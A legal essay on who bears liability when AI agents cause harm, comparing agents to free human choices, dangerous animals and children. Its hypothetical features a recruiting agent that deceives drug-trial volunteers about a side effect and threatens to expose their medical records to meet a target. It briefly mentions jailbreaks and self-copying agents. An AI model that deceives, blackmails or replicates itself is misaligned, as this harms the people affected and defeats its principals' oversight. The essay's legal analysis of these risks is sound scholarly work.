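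The reasons for the free-choice test apply to persons, although an AI agent could satisfy a crude version of it. Nobody threatened the agent in the drug trial, it planned its letters, and its records contained the side effect that it left out. But the judges in *Kennedy* wanted to respect the autonomy of competent adults, and they excluded the young, the vulnerable and people acting under duress, deception or mistake. Williams's reason was that the guilt of the person who performs the final act pushes the accessories into the background, and a system without moral agency has no guilt.

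If an AI system is not a person, its act cannot break the chain as Bosque's did. Criminal lawyers would compare the system to an innocent agent, such as a small child whom an adult sends into a shop to steal. The law treats the adult as the thief. The comparison works well for a fraudster who uses an AI agent to deceive a victim, but less well for a developer that never wanted anyone deceived.

Treating the AI's act as an event rather than a free choice would remove one defence, but the developer could still argue that the act was a freak occurrence. Events that nobody chose can also break the chain of causation if they are extraordinary enough. A driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg is not normally liable for her death if lightning strikes her in the hospital car park. Hart and Honoré gave coincidences of this sort the same effect as free choices.

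*Corr* suggests another reason why a developer should find it hard to avoid liability by pointing to its agent's choice. The employer could not rely on Corr's decision because its own negligence had damaged his ability to decide. Similarly, if a recruiting agent cannot see why threatening volunteers is wrong, that is partly because of how the developer trained it. The analogy is imperfect, since Corr lost a capacity that the agent may never have had. But it would be odd if a developer were in a stronger legal position than the employer because its agent lacked judgment from the start.

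### Harm within the risk

American lawyers have another test for these cases, in section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in the part on physical and emotional harm. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes Restatements of the common law, which are not binding but which courts often follow. Section 34 applies when a force of nature or an independent act also helps to cause the harm. It limits the defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

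The Restatement illustrates the idea with a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a child. She drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot somebody. The broken toe is outside that risk, so he is not liable for it. If she had shot her brother, the injury would have been within the risk, even though she pulled the trigger.

Section 34 treats human acts and natural forces alike. In Bazargan-Forward's bulldozer cases, one employee is careless to leave the keys because somebody might take the machine, and another is careless to forget the brake because the machine might roll. Both are therefore liable for the damage. Under the free-choice test, the employee who left the keys could escape liability because the vandal acted deliberately and knew what she was doing.

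English law sometimes reaches the American result. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk hanged himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because it was what the police had a duty to guard against. Lord Hoffmann, whom the High Court quoted in *Corr*, called this duty "very unusual" and said it arose from the authorities' complete control over prisoners and the special danger of suicide in custody. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) had applied similar reasoning to officers when people in their custody damage others' property.

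However, Lord Rodger, also quoted in the High Court judgment, held in 2004 that a new intervening act may protect a defendant from liability even for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The law departs from Frowe here mainly because a responsible person has made a free choice. If an AI agent is not responsible for its choices, that reason does not apply to it, and the two tests lead to much the same question of whether the developer should have guarded against conduct of this kind.

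### The recruiting agent under both tests

Suppose the developer in the drug trial tested the agent on a thousand simulated tasks before release, and in thirty of them it fell behind a target and lied to catch up. The developer released the agent without fixing the problem or warning customers, and the volunteers later fell ill from the side effect that the letters omitted.

The free-choice test requires checking every decision between the release and the illness. The drug company's decision to rent the agent was free and deliberate, but its staff did not know that the agent would lie and were not trying to exploit the fault. The agent's decision to lie is not a person's decision. The volunteers who agreed to take the drug were competent adults, as Bosque was, but they had been misled about the risk. Their position is stronger than Farquhar's, since he knew what was in the glass. The chain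 therefore holds, unless a volunteer had read about the side effect elsewhere and joined the trial anyway. A court might well find that such a volunteer made an informed choice.

The result changes if a manager at the drug company discovers that the agent tends to lie and sets it an impossible target to take advantage of that. Because the manager knowingly exploits a situation the developer created, the free-choice test could protect the developer. Section 34 would not, if the danger that customers would misuse the agent in this way was part of what made the release careless.

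Applying section 34 to the original case starts with identifying what the developer did wrong. It released an agent it knew was deceptive, which was careless because people might rely on false information and be harmed. The illnesses are harm of that kind. If a bus instead hit a volunteer on the way to her first appointment, her injury would fall outside that risk, even though she would have been at home without the agent's letter.

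The agent's threats to reveal medical histories are a harder case, because the tests had shown lying but no blackmail. The threats fall outside the relevant risk if that risk is that the agent will make false statements, but within it if the risk is that the agent will mistreat people when honest methods fail. Section 34 does not settle how broadly to describe the risk, and the judges in *Corr* disagreed over the same problem. Baker looked for a foreseeable suicide, whereas the House of Lords found it enough that psychiatric injury was foreseeable and that suicide was a familiar consequence of it.

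Section 34 is also of little use against a careful developer, because it only limits liability for conduct that is already wrongful. If the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and found no problems, the volunteers would have to show that the release was careless for some other reason or rely on strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. McMahan's conscientious driver would likewise owe nothing in negligence, although McMahan thinks he is liable to defensive force.

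### Looking through the AI to human choices

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's independence should not shield the people behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners cannot sue any of these programs. The user gave only a general instruction, knew nothing of the copying and may have had no practical way to supervise it. The developer can reply that CreatorBot is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Because the user and the developer each have a defence, the copyright owners may recover nothing.

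Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and used it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A court would place this evidence in a graph of the causal links between people, companies and AI systems, then apportion fault among developers, deployers, users and anyone who had retrained the model. They call the method a legal fiction and compare it to older ones. Roman slaves, for instance, had no legal personality, but a master who let a slave use a fund to trade was liable to creditors up to its value, and for the full debt if he had ordered the deal.

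The proposal fits well with section 34. A court must identify which risks made the developer's conduct wrongful, and an agent's safety features are good evidence of which risks the developer considered and what it did about them. If the recruiting agent had a filter against fraud that the developer switched off whenever a customer set a deadline, the deceitful letters would fall within the risk the developer accepted. The agent's act would then help prove the developer's fault, so it could hardly count as a new act that cancels the developer's liability.

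This reasoning depends on a legal assumption and a factual one. Mukherjee and Chang treat an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, and oppose making it a legal person. A legislature could change that, and the free-choice test might then regain some force. The factual assumption is that an AI system's behaviour reveals human choices because its training rewards it for patterns resembling human decisions. This is plausible for a safety filter that someone designed, but less plausible for a strategy that surprised everyone. Even if the recruiting agent predicted that its letters would mislead people, this does not show that anyone at the developer predicted it.

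In earlier work, they described human and machine contributions as so entangled that they create a "fundamental unmappability", which makes it even harder to see how a graph could divide the fault precisely. The graph may still help a court identify a developer that ignored a warning, but a developer that had no warning may not be at fault.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on autonomous acts

England has no statute like California's AB 316, which stops defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously, so the question falls to the common law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its view on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it. Six barristers drafted the statement, which followed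 a public consultation in January and February and covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). It does not bind any court, but lawyers expect it to be influential because judges have decided so few cases about AI.

The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". In the same passage, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it says that much will depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy and the supervision that somebody exercised or should have exercised over it. According to the law firm, the Taskforce thinks developers are more likely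 to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. If the law treated an AI agent's independence as a free choice, greater autonomy would instead make developers less likely to be liable.

When a bad actor misuses an AI system, however, the Taskforce thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. Unlike an AI system's choice to do harm, a competent adult's usually breaks the chain of causation, which is close to the difference between Bosque and Corr.

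"Highly likely" does not mean strict liability. Strict liability may apply under product liability rules, but Pinsent Masons notes that courts commonly assess liability imposed by law under the principles of negligence, and a negligence claim fails if the defendant took reasonable care. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says only that developers and deployers "could" be liable for foreseeable autonomous acts. The phrase "acts of the kind in question" also leaves open how broadly to describe the kind of act. A developer will want to describe it as blackmail over medical records by a recruiting agent, of which there may be no earlier example. The volunteers will describe it as an agent behaving badly to meet a target, and each published test or incident of that sort will make the act harder to call unforeseeable.

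The drug company is likely to share the liability, since it could have had someone read the letters. That failure would not reduce the volunteers' compensation, because the Taskforce's defence of contributory negligence covers only fault by the person harmed. If the drug company sued the developer for its own losses, a court could reduce the award because the company failed to have the letters read.

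Even if the law favors the volunteers, they might struggle to prove their case. The Law Gazette reports the drafters' warning that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions. A volunteer would have to show that she would have stayed out of the trial if the letter had been honest. She might also have to show that the developer's carelessness led to the lie, although the drug company's instructions could also have produced it. That evidence would be in the agent's logs and the developer's test results, and she would probably need a court order to see them.

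## Keepers of dangerous animals, from the circus elephant to the straying horses

The volunteers in the drug trial would have a much easier case if they did not have to prove that anyone was careless. English law already gives this advantage to many people injured by animals. The keeper often has to pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Like the recruiting agent, an animal pursues its own goals by its own means, often against its keeper's wishes, and cannot recognise moral reasons or answer for what it does.

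### A trained elephant and a dog

The best-known case is the Queen's Bench Division's *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957). A married couple of very short stature exhibited themselves in a booth at a funfair next to the circus. The circus had banned dogs, but the couple's manager kept one beside the booth. According to StudyBuddy Pro's summary for law students, *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd*, the dog barked as the elephants came along the passage, and the frightened elephants turned and knocked down the booth.

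Mr Justice Devlin held the circus liable even though the elephants were tame Burmese animals and somebody else had brought in the dog that upset them. He also awarded the husband the earnings he had lost by staying off work while his wife recovered.

Devlin was applying an old rule, which Mulheron (2016) explains in *Liability for animals*. The law presumed that anyone who kept a wild animal knew it was vicious, and no evidence could rebut this. The keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if he actually knew that particular animal was vicious. Elephants, bears and zebras counted as wild, while dogs and horses counted as tame. Camels also counted as tame, after one crushed a visitor's hand at the zoo in Regent's Park and experts testified that people elsewhere used camels to carry loads.

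### Dangerous species and known characteristics

The *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules in England and Wales but kept two classes of animal. Under section 2(1), a keeper is liable for any damage done by an animal of a dangerous species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if its adults are normally likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any at all. The camel would probably count as dangerous today, since domestication in other countries no longer matters.

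For a dangerous species, the keeper's precautions and knowledge make no difference to liability. Because section 2(1) covers "any damage", the keeper would presumably be liable even if an elephant merely stumbled and hurt someone, whereas the hunter is not liable when the shotgun breaks the child's toe. The keeper has a defence if the accident was entirely the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, and some trespassers cannot claim. A later judgment published by the National Archives therefore describes the liability as "strict, albeit not absolute".

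Section 2(2) covers every other species, including horses and dogs. The keeper is liable only if three conditions hold:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or any damage it caused was likely to be severe.
- The danger came from a characteristic that is unusual for the species, or one that the species normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
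- The keeper knew about that characteristic.

The second condition is badly drafted, and it took a road accident and three courts to establish what it means.

### The horses on the A380

Shortly after midnight on 29 August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home along the A380, a dual carriageway. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor* (2001), he saw a loose horse ahead and slowed from 60 mph to about 30 or 40. A second horse, which he had not seen, then crashed into his car. The horse died and Mirvahedy was seriously injured.

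The horses belonged to Andrew and Susan Henley, who kept them in a field about a mile away. Something had terrified the horses, though nobody discovered what, and they had broken through an electric fence and a second fence, then run up a track and along a minor road. The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate for "these normally docile horses", so the Henleys had not been negligent. But Susan Henley, an experienced horsewoman, readily agreed that she knew frightened horses run away and may ignore obstacles.

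Any horse might have done the same if frightened enough. In an earlier case, Lord Justice Lloyd had thought it made no sense to hold a keeper liable when an animal behaves as others of its species would in those circumstances. The Court of Appeal followed two dog cases instead. In one of them, an untrained Alsatian guarding a scrapyard at night attacked an intruder. Lord Denning called it "just a typical guard dog", but its tendency to bite still met the second condition because the dog showed it only in particular circumstances. The same was true of the horses, which were calm in their field and became dangerous only when they panicked.

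The Henleys lost *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls thought there were good policy arguments on both sides. People who knowingly keep an animal that is dangerous in some circumstances should perhaps bear the risk, but the risks from ordinary animals may be part of "the normal give and take of life". He held that Parliament had already made this choice and that the judges only had to interpret the Act.

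Section 2(2) does not cover every danger from a domestic animal. Lord Nicholls discussed a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, but according to Mulheron, he thought the cow's weight does not meet the second condition because being that heavy is normal for all cows at all times.

Many keepers thought even this left them with too much liability. An MP introduced a Bill to restore the balance he believed the Act had struck before *Mirvahedy* (Hansard, 2008). He had in mind horses, ponies and cows "rather than tigers or snakes". Neither this Bill nor the other attempts at reform that Mulheron lists changed the law.

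The Henleys would probably have won under the usual American rules. The Restatement (Third) of Torts makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes, much as section 2(1) does. For other animals, strict liability requires a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category, and bolting in terror is not abnormal for a horse. The American rule is harsher in another respect, because the owner need only have had reason to know of the tendency. Many states also have statutes that make owners liable for a dog's first bite, whatever they knew.

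### Why the keeper pays

An animal's behaviour does not break the chain of causation under the free-choice test, because it is not the decision of an informed adult. This explains why a keeper can be liable, but not why the Henleys had to pay even though their fence was good enough.

The keepers of the straying horses chose to keep them, and McMahan's argument about the conscientious driver rests on a similar choice. But if that choice were enough for liability, too many people would be liable. Mulheron describes a case in which Hector, a Great Dane weighing twelve and a half stone, bumped into a man running beside a river in Leeds, who fell down a slope and badly broke his ankle. Hector's owner had chosen to keep a very large dog, but the runner lost his case because Hector had never done anything like it before.

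English law therefore treats the circus the way McMahan treats the driver, but it treats Hector's owner more the way Quong treats careful drivers. Few people would claim a right that others not walk a friendly dog. Choosing to create a risk seems to justify strict liability only when the risk is unusual.

Someone who kept a tiger at a loss would be just as liable for accidents it caused as a circus that profits from its elephants, although the profit may make the circus's liability seem fairer. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, people who take in an animal to prevent damage or to return it to its owner do not become its keepers merely by holding it. These people usually gain nothing, but they did not create the risk either, so the exemption is weak evidence that profit matters.

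The keeper's control over the risk is a better reason for strict liability. The circus decided which passage the elephants used and who went with them. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, suggests that strict liability is fair when keepers can control a risk much better than its potential victims can, for example with exotic animals that the public knows little about.

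A keeper can be liable without controlling the animal when the harm happens, as with the horses on the A380. People remain keepers of an animal they have lost or given up until someone else becomes its keeper. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* gives the example of an abandoned dog, whose former owner is still its keeper if it bites someone. The control that matters is the keeper's earlier power to decide whether and where to keep the animal. A court assessing negligence will look at the fence, but it will rarely consider whether anyone should keep horses a mile from a dual carriageway. A keeper who has to pay for every accident has a reason to consider the location as well as the fence.

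Finally, nobody can sue an elephant. That doesn't explain why its keeper should pay, because the law could leave the loss with the victim. Someone can also be liable for harm done by another who can be sued. Employers, for example, are liable for many wrongs by employees who could be sued themselves.

The best explanation for strict liability is that the keeper chose to expose other people to an unusual danger and had far more control over it than they did. That can be true of a keeper who did nothing wrong, so strict liability resembles responsibility without culpability.

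The Act also lets someone protecting livestock kill a dog that is attacking it if they reasonably believe there is no other reasonable way to stop the attack. Provided they tell the police within 48 hours, the dog's owner has no claim for its loss. The requirement that there be no other reasonable way is close to the necessity condition in the ethics of defence. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could disable an agent that was attacking its computers and owe the developer no compensation, unless blocking the agent would have been enough.

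### Is a frontier model a dangerous species?

The Act does not define "animal", but Mulheron cites a dictionary definition that limits the word to living organisms. A court therefore could not simply apply the Act to software. Parliament would have to pass a new law and decide whether to treat frontier models, the most capable models of their time, like elephants or like horses.

In one sense these models are more domesticated than any horse, since developers train them to be useful and many people use them every day. But the circus elephants were also trained, and that did not change their species. Domestication probably matters because people in Britain have lived with horses for centuries and know roughly what to expect from them, while nobody has comparable experience of a model released last month. The Act also counts each sub-species and variety as a species, so by analogy each new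 model might need its own assessment.

A species is also dangerous only if its members are likely to do severe damage unless restrained, or if any damage they do is likely to be severe. That suggests judging a model without its filters and monitoring, which are the equivalent of a fence. Unlike an elephant's strength, however, the damage a model can do depends on what people connect it to. A model that can only recommend restaurants is fairly harmless, but the same model might be dangerous with access to a hospital's records. It would therefore make more sense to classify a model together with its access than to call every frontier model dangerous.

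Parliament could also copy the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. As Mulheron explains, it lists dangerous animals in a schedule and requires their keepers to have a licence and insurance. With a list, developers would know in advance which rules applied to them, and insurance would help if the damage was more than a developer could pay for.

The recruiting agent that lied in its developer's tests fits section 2(2) well. The courts have interpreted "likely" to mean only that the damage is reasonably to be expected, and people who take a drug without knowing its side effects may well fall ill. The agent's dishonesty appears only under pressure, much as horses bolt only when something frightens them, and the developer knows about it from the tests. Under a rule like section 2(2), the developer would be liable even if it had added a sensible filter that failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

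Under the American rule for domestic animals, a developer's strict liability might depend on how other companies' products behave. If every developer's agents lie when they miss a target, the tendency is not abnormal for the category and strict liability does not apply. A developer would then be better off if its agents' fault were common across the industry. *Mirvahedy* avoids this result because a characteristic that is normal for the species can still give rise to strict liability.

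Requiring knowledge creates a different problem, because a developer that never tests its agent may never learn about its faults. But Susan Henley only had to know how frightened horses behave, not that these particular horses would bolt. A developer that knows how other companies' agents behave under pressure would be in a similar position, and developers have had a harder time claiming ignorance since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

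### The proposal to make the user a keeper

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests adapting the Animals Act for AI agents. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent hires people through online labour platforms, and they may not know what they are helping to build. Krook concludes that possibly nobody is guilty, because the user intended no crime, the agent cannot have criminal intent, and the developer did not foresee the scheme.

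Under the proposal, the user would be the agent's keeper and would be strictly liable after losing control of an agent they knew to be a "dangerous species", for example because it had known criminal tendencies or lacked safeguards. Krook worries that this would not work if misbehaviour is "random and sporadic", since a user might have no way of knowing the agent was dangerous.

This worry comes partly from combining the two halves of section 2. Under section 2(1), which covers dangerous species, the keeper's knowledge is irrelevant. Krook's example, a dog known to have attacked people, falls under section 2(2). If a new law classed certain agents as dangerous and followed section 2(1), their keepers would be liable however rare or random the agents' misbehaviour.

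Section 2(2) would be hard to apply to random misbehaviour, even if everyone knew about it. If all agents of a certain kind failed in one task out of 10,000, whatever the circumstances, that tendency would be normal for the kind at all times, like the weight of a cow, so it would probably not meet the second condition.

The same failure rate shows why the user is a poor choice of keeper. Someone who gives the agent fifty tasks a year has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure that year. If the agent performs a million tasks a day across all its users, the developer should expect about a hundred failures a day. The developer can estimate how many tasks will fail, though not which ones, and can insure against the failures or raise its prices to cover the cost.

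Under the Act, a keeper is someone who owns an animal or has it in their possession, and an animal can have several keepers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers both owns and possesses it. Its user is more like a customer at a riding school than a keeper, although someone who downloads a model and runs it at home would be closer to a keeper.

A claim between two keepers can depend on what each of them knew. The Court of Appeal discusses an earlier case in which a horse bolted at a tractor and threw its regular rider, who died. The owner knew that the horse was frightened of agricultural machinery, but the rider did not. The court in that case held that her estate could sue the owner even though she was also a keeper. By the same reasoning, a drug company that itself suffered damage could sue a developer that had concealed its test results.

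Krook also proposes strict criminal liability for developers, by analogy with chemical manufacturers. The offences would concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures, so harm to several sick volunteers would probably not qualify. The Animals Act, by contrast, makes keepers strictly liable to pay damages but does not make them guilty of a crime. It mainly covers injury and damage to property, so people who lost only their savings in the pyramid scheme would need a broader law.

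### Where the comparison breaks down

Bertram Mills did not make its elephants afraid of dogs, whereas a developer chooses the data and rewards that produce its agent's tendencies. The developer does not choose every tendency, but it has some control long before there is an agent to contain. This is a reason to demand more of developers than of keepers, and it makes developers more like parents, who also shape the character of those in their charge.

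Trained animals are a partial exception. In a case that the Court of Appeal discusses, a police dog slipped its collar and bit an officer who was chasing a suspect. The claim failed on causation, but the judges disagreed about which characteristic was relevant. Lord Justice Pill thought it was the ability of all Alsatians to respond to training, rather than this dog's trained tendency to bite. If courts took his approach to AI, a developer could describe a fault it trained into its agent as a normal ability to learn. It is hard to see why a defendant that did the training should benefit from that description.

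Models can also be copied exactly, so a test of one copy is evidence about all the others, whereas Hector's good behaviour reveals little about the next Great Dane. A developer can correct every copy it runs itself, and both facts increase its responsibility. It has much less control over copies other people have downloaded, and under the Act's definition those people would become keepers. If an agent copied itself onto a stranger's server, the developer would still be a keeper, like the person who abandoned the dog. The stranger might technically possess the copy, but it would be unfair to hold them liable for something they did not know was there.

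Several copies of an AI system may be dangerous together even if each seems safe alone. Mulheron describes seven Jack Russell terriers that ran onto a neighbour's property and bit a small child more than a hundred times. Experts could not point to a similar attack by the breed. The court still found the owner negligent, because he should have foreseen that a pack might attack a small child. A company that runs many agents at once may likewise need to test them as a group.

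Unlike an elephant, an AI agent can follow a developer's instruction not to deceive anyone. If it reliably obeys such instructions, that is a reason to treat it as tame. But other people can give it instructions too. If a user orders an agent to commit fraud, the agent is more like a weapon than a straying animal, and the user is the obvious person to hold responsible.

Jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, are a harder case. The circus in *Behrens* was liable even though someone else had brought in the dog. But the Court of Appeal describes an earlier case in which a malicious intruder let horses out onto a road. The claim against their keeper failed because the intruder's act, rather than the horses' behaviour, was the effective cause of the accident. Krook would let developers use a jailbreak as a defence only if the method was sophisticated, so that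 they could not use it to excuse weak safeguards.

The deployer often controls many of the restraints on an AI system. The drug company let the agent send letters that its staff had not read, and it might have to bear most of the cost if the developer had warned it to check them. The developer could then argue that the company voluntarily accepted the risk by going ahead despite the warning, but it could not make that argument against the volunteers, who had no part in the decision.

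## Parents and guardians, from the Borstal boys to the Crumbleys

English law can make an animal's keeper pay however careful they were, but it normally makes parents and guardians pay only for their own carelessness. A child or a young offender can follow instructions, recognise at least some moral reasons and deserve punishment. A guardian can therefore argue more plausibly than a keeper that the harm was someone else's doing, and the courts have had to decide when that argument succeeds.

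### The escape from Brownsea Island

In September 1962, three officers were supervising a group of Borstal trainees on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. Borstals held young offenders and tried to reform them through training. During the night, seven trainees escaped, took a yacht and ran it into another moored nearby. They then boarded the second yacht and damaged it further. Its owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

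In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords assumed that the owners could prove what they alleged, because no court had yet heard the evidence. By their account, the officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed instead. All seven escapers had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before. The harbour held many boats, and the trainees could easily board one.

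The Home Office argued that a person is not liable for another adult's wrong unless that adult is their employee or is acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the owners were suing over the officers' own carelessness, not the trainees' wrong, and that the officers should have known such carelessness would probably lead to damage of this kind.

Lord Reid still had to explain why the trainees' decision to steal a boat did not break the chain of causation. His test was that the later human act must have been "something very likely to happen". A "mere foreseeable possibility" was not enough. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning a large prize, but nobody would call the prize a natural and probable result of buying the ticket. If the later act was likely, he didn't think it mattered whether it was innocent or criminal. The only difference he saw between adults and children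 was that a court would more readily find that an adult's act had broken the chain.

Lord Reid's wording varies between "likely" and "very likely", and for an AI agent it matters whether a particular harm has to be likely or only some harm of that kind. The recruiting agent that lied in thirty of its thousand simulated tasks is unlikely to lie in any one task, but the chance of at least one lie in a hundred independent tasks is about 95%. Lord Reid relied on a Scottish case that supports looking at the overall chance. A promoter advertised that a balloon would land at a recreation ground, but it came down in a nearby field, where the crowd rushed in and ruined the crops. The promoter could very easily have foreseen that it would land in somebody's field, even if he could not easily have foreseen which one, and the court let the claim go ahead.

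Lord Reid left guardians some room to take risks. Borstals gave trainees as much freedom as possible because the authorities believed this helped to reform them, and he held that officials would not be liable if they took due care in weighing that benefit against the danger to neighbours. A developer also weighs the benefits of a more independent agent against its dangers. But Parliament had given the officials their discretion, whereas a private company has no such authority to decide how much risk strangers should bear. And the Brownsea officers had no discretion to exercise, since they had disobeyed their orders.

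### What the Crumbleys knew

James and Jennifer Crumbley lived in Oxford, Michigan, with their fifteen-year-old son. On 30 November 2021 he shot dead four students at his high school and injured six others and a teacher. In *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (2023), Judge Murray set out the evidence from a preliminary hearing.

In March 2021 the son sent his mother messages about an intruder in the house and a demon that was throwing bowls. She sometimes replied only the next day, or not at all. He told a friend that when he asked his parents for medical help, his father gave him some pills and told him to "suck it up" while his mother laughed. There was no evidence that the parents saw his messages to the friend or read his journal, in which all 21 written pages mentioned plans for a school shooting.

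Four days before the shooting, the father went to a gun shop with his son and bought a 9mm handgun that came with two locks. The next day the mother took the boy to a shooting range and described the gun online as his Christmas present. On 29 November a teacher saw the boy looking at ammunition on his phone. His mother texted him that she wasn't angry, adding, "You have to learn not to get caught."

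On the morning of the shooting, a teacher found a maths worksheet on which the boy had drawn a similar gun and a person bleeding from bullet holes, and written "Help me". A school counsellor, Shawn Hopkins, called in the parents and recommended that they take him to a doctor or therapist that day. His mother objected that they had to go back to work, and his father did not disagree. They did not tell Hopkins about the gun, and nobody searched the boy's backpack, which held it. The boy began shooting about two hours after his parents left. The police found the gun locks in the parents' house, still in their original packaging.

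Prosecutors charged each parent with four counts of involuntary manslaughter, alleging that their gross negligence had caused the deaths. The parents replied that their son's intentional murders had broken the chain of causation, as a third party's intentional misconduct generally does in Michigan. Murray held that such misconduct breaks the chain only because it is usually unforeseeable, and that a reasonable juror could find this shooting foreseeable. The parents argued that no parent could foresee a mass shooting by their child, but Murray held that the number of victims mattered less than whether the parents could foresee that their son would shoot someone that day.

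Murray also doubted that the son's act was the kind of event that could release his parents from responsibility. In an 1878 Michigan case, a man knocked someone to the ground and a horse then killed the victim. The man had no connection with the horse, and the court overturned his manslaughter conviction. The Crumbleys' conduct, by contrast, was "inexorably intertwined" with their son's. They had left his illness untreated, given him the gun and refused to take him home. A developer's connection with its agent is at least as close, so this reasoning would make it difficult for the developer to treat the agent as an unconnected third party.

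The ruling decided only that there was enough evidence of causation for a trial, and Murray tied it to these "unique facts". Judge Riordan, who agreed with him in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (2023), thought the result might easily have been different without the drawing. Parents who let a troubled teenager use a car, he wrote, should not automatically be criminally liable if the teenager harms someone with it. Maxwell reports in *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case in son's 2023 death* (2026) that a Michigan judge has since dismissed a manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver who killed an eighteen-year-old, and that the victim's mother is appealing.

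Riordan also explained why it was defensible to charge the parents but not Hopkins, the counsellor. Hopkins had seen the drawing and knew that the boy shot guns as a hobby, but he didn't know that the parents had just bought the boy a gun. He might have inferred that the boy was thinking about violence, but not that he had a gun available. If the developer in the drug trial doesn't share its test results, the drug company is in a similar position to Hopkins. Its staff can see that the recruiting agent is falling behind its target, but they don't know what the agent tends to do when that happens.

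### The convictions and the appeals

Juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley at separate trials in 2024, and each was sentenced to 10 to 15 years. According to Berg's *Michigan Court of Appeals won't hear Oxford shooter's parents' appeals separately*, they were the first American parents convicted of manslaughter for a mass shooting by their child. They maintain that they knew nothing of their son's plans and did not notice his mental state getting worse.

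Both parents asked for a new trial because prosecutors had not disclosed agreements with two former school employees, as Court TV reports in *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley's convictions*. Judge Cheryl Matthews refused in June 2025. She found that prosecutors had wilfully withheld evidence, but did not find that the evidence would have changed the result enough to undermine the verdicts. The parents appealed, and the Michigan Court of Appeals decided to consider the two cases together. In July 2025 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to release Jennifer Crumbley on bond during her appeal, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025). Coverage of the son's case in September 2026, including CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review of Oxford High School shooter's life sentence*, mentions the parents' convictions but no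 decision on their appeals.

Their son had pleaded guilty to 24 charges, including first-degree murder, and a judge sentenced him to life without parole. The September 2026 order required the Court of Appeals to reconsider his sentence, partly because of claims about how his lawyers had handled an expert witness, but left his conviction and sentence in place.

The courts held the son fully responsible for premeditated murder, but that did not clear his parents. Punishing him as an adult was consistent with punishing them for failing to control a child, because the charges concerned different conduct. He chose to kill, and they left a gun within reach of someone who was showing signs that he might. The courts could therefore blame the parents without blaming him any less. Likewise, if an AI agent could one day bear blame for its choices, that alone would not clear a developer that had ignored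 comparable warnings.

The son's choice counted for more in a civil case about the school. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the Court of Appeals ruled for the school because of governmental immunity, and stressed that the teenager "made the definite and premeditated decision" to bring the gun. Michigan's immunity statute protects public employees unless their gross negligence was *the* proximate cause of an injury, which is much harder to show than that it was *a* proximate cause. A legislature could protect AI developers with the same small change of wording.

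### Custody, formation and creation

People might hold parents responsible for what a child does because the parents had custody of the child, formed its character, or brought it into being. Usually all three reasons apply to a child's parents, but one can apply without the others.

Custody is the power to supervise and restrain someone, along with the duty to use it. The officers on Brownsea Island had only custody of the trainees, whom other people had brought up. Custody was also central to the case against the Crumbleys, whom prosecutors accused of storing a gun where their son could get it and of failing to take reasonable care to control him.

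Shaping someone's character matters much less in criminal law, which, as Riordan wrote, does not punish poor parenting, but it can still matter morally. Suppose a father teaches his son to despise a neighbouring family and praises him whenever he bullies them. If the son attacks them while the father is abroad, the father could not have stopped him that day, but surely he is partly to blame for the attack.

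Having created a child is the weakest ground for holding parents responsible for the harm the child does. McMahan did not think a murderer's mother was responsible for the murder just because she had given birth to him, and if she were, the parents of every murderer would be responsible too. Creating a child does give parents a duty to look after him while he cannot look after himself, which includes keeping him from hurting others.

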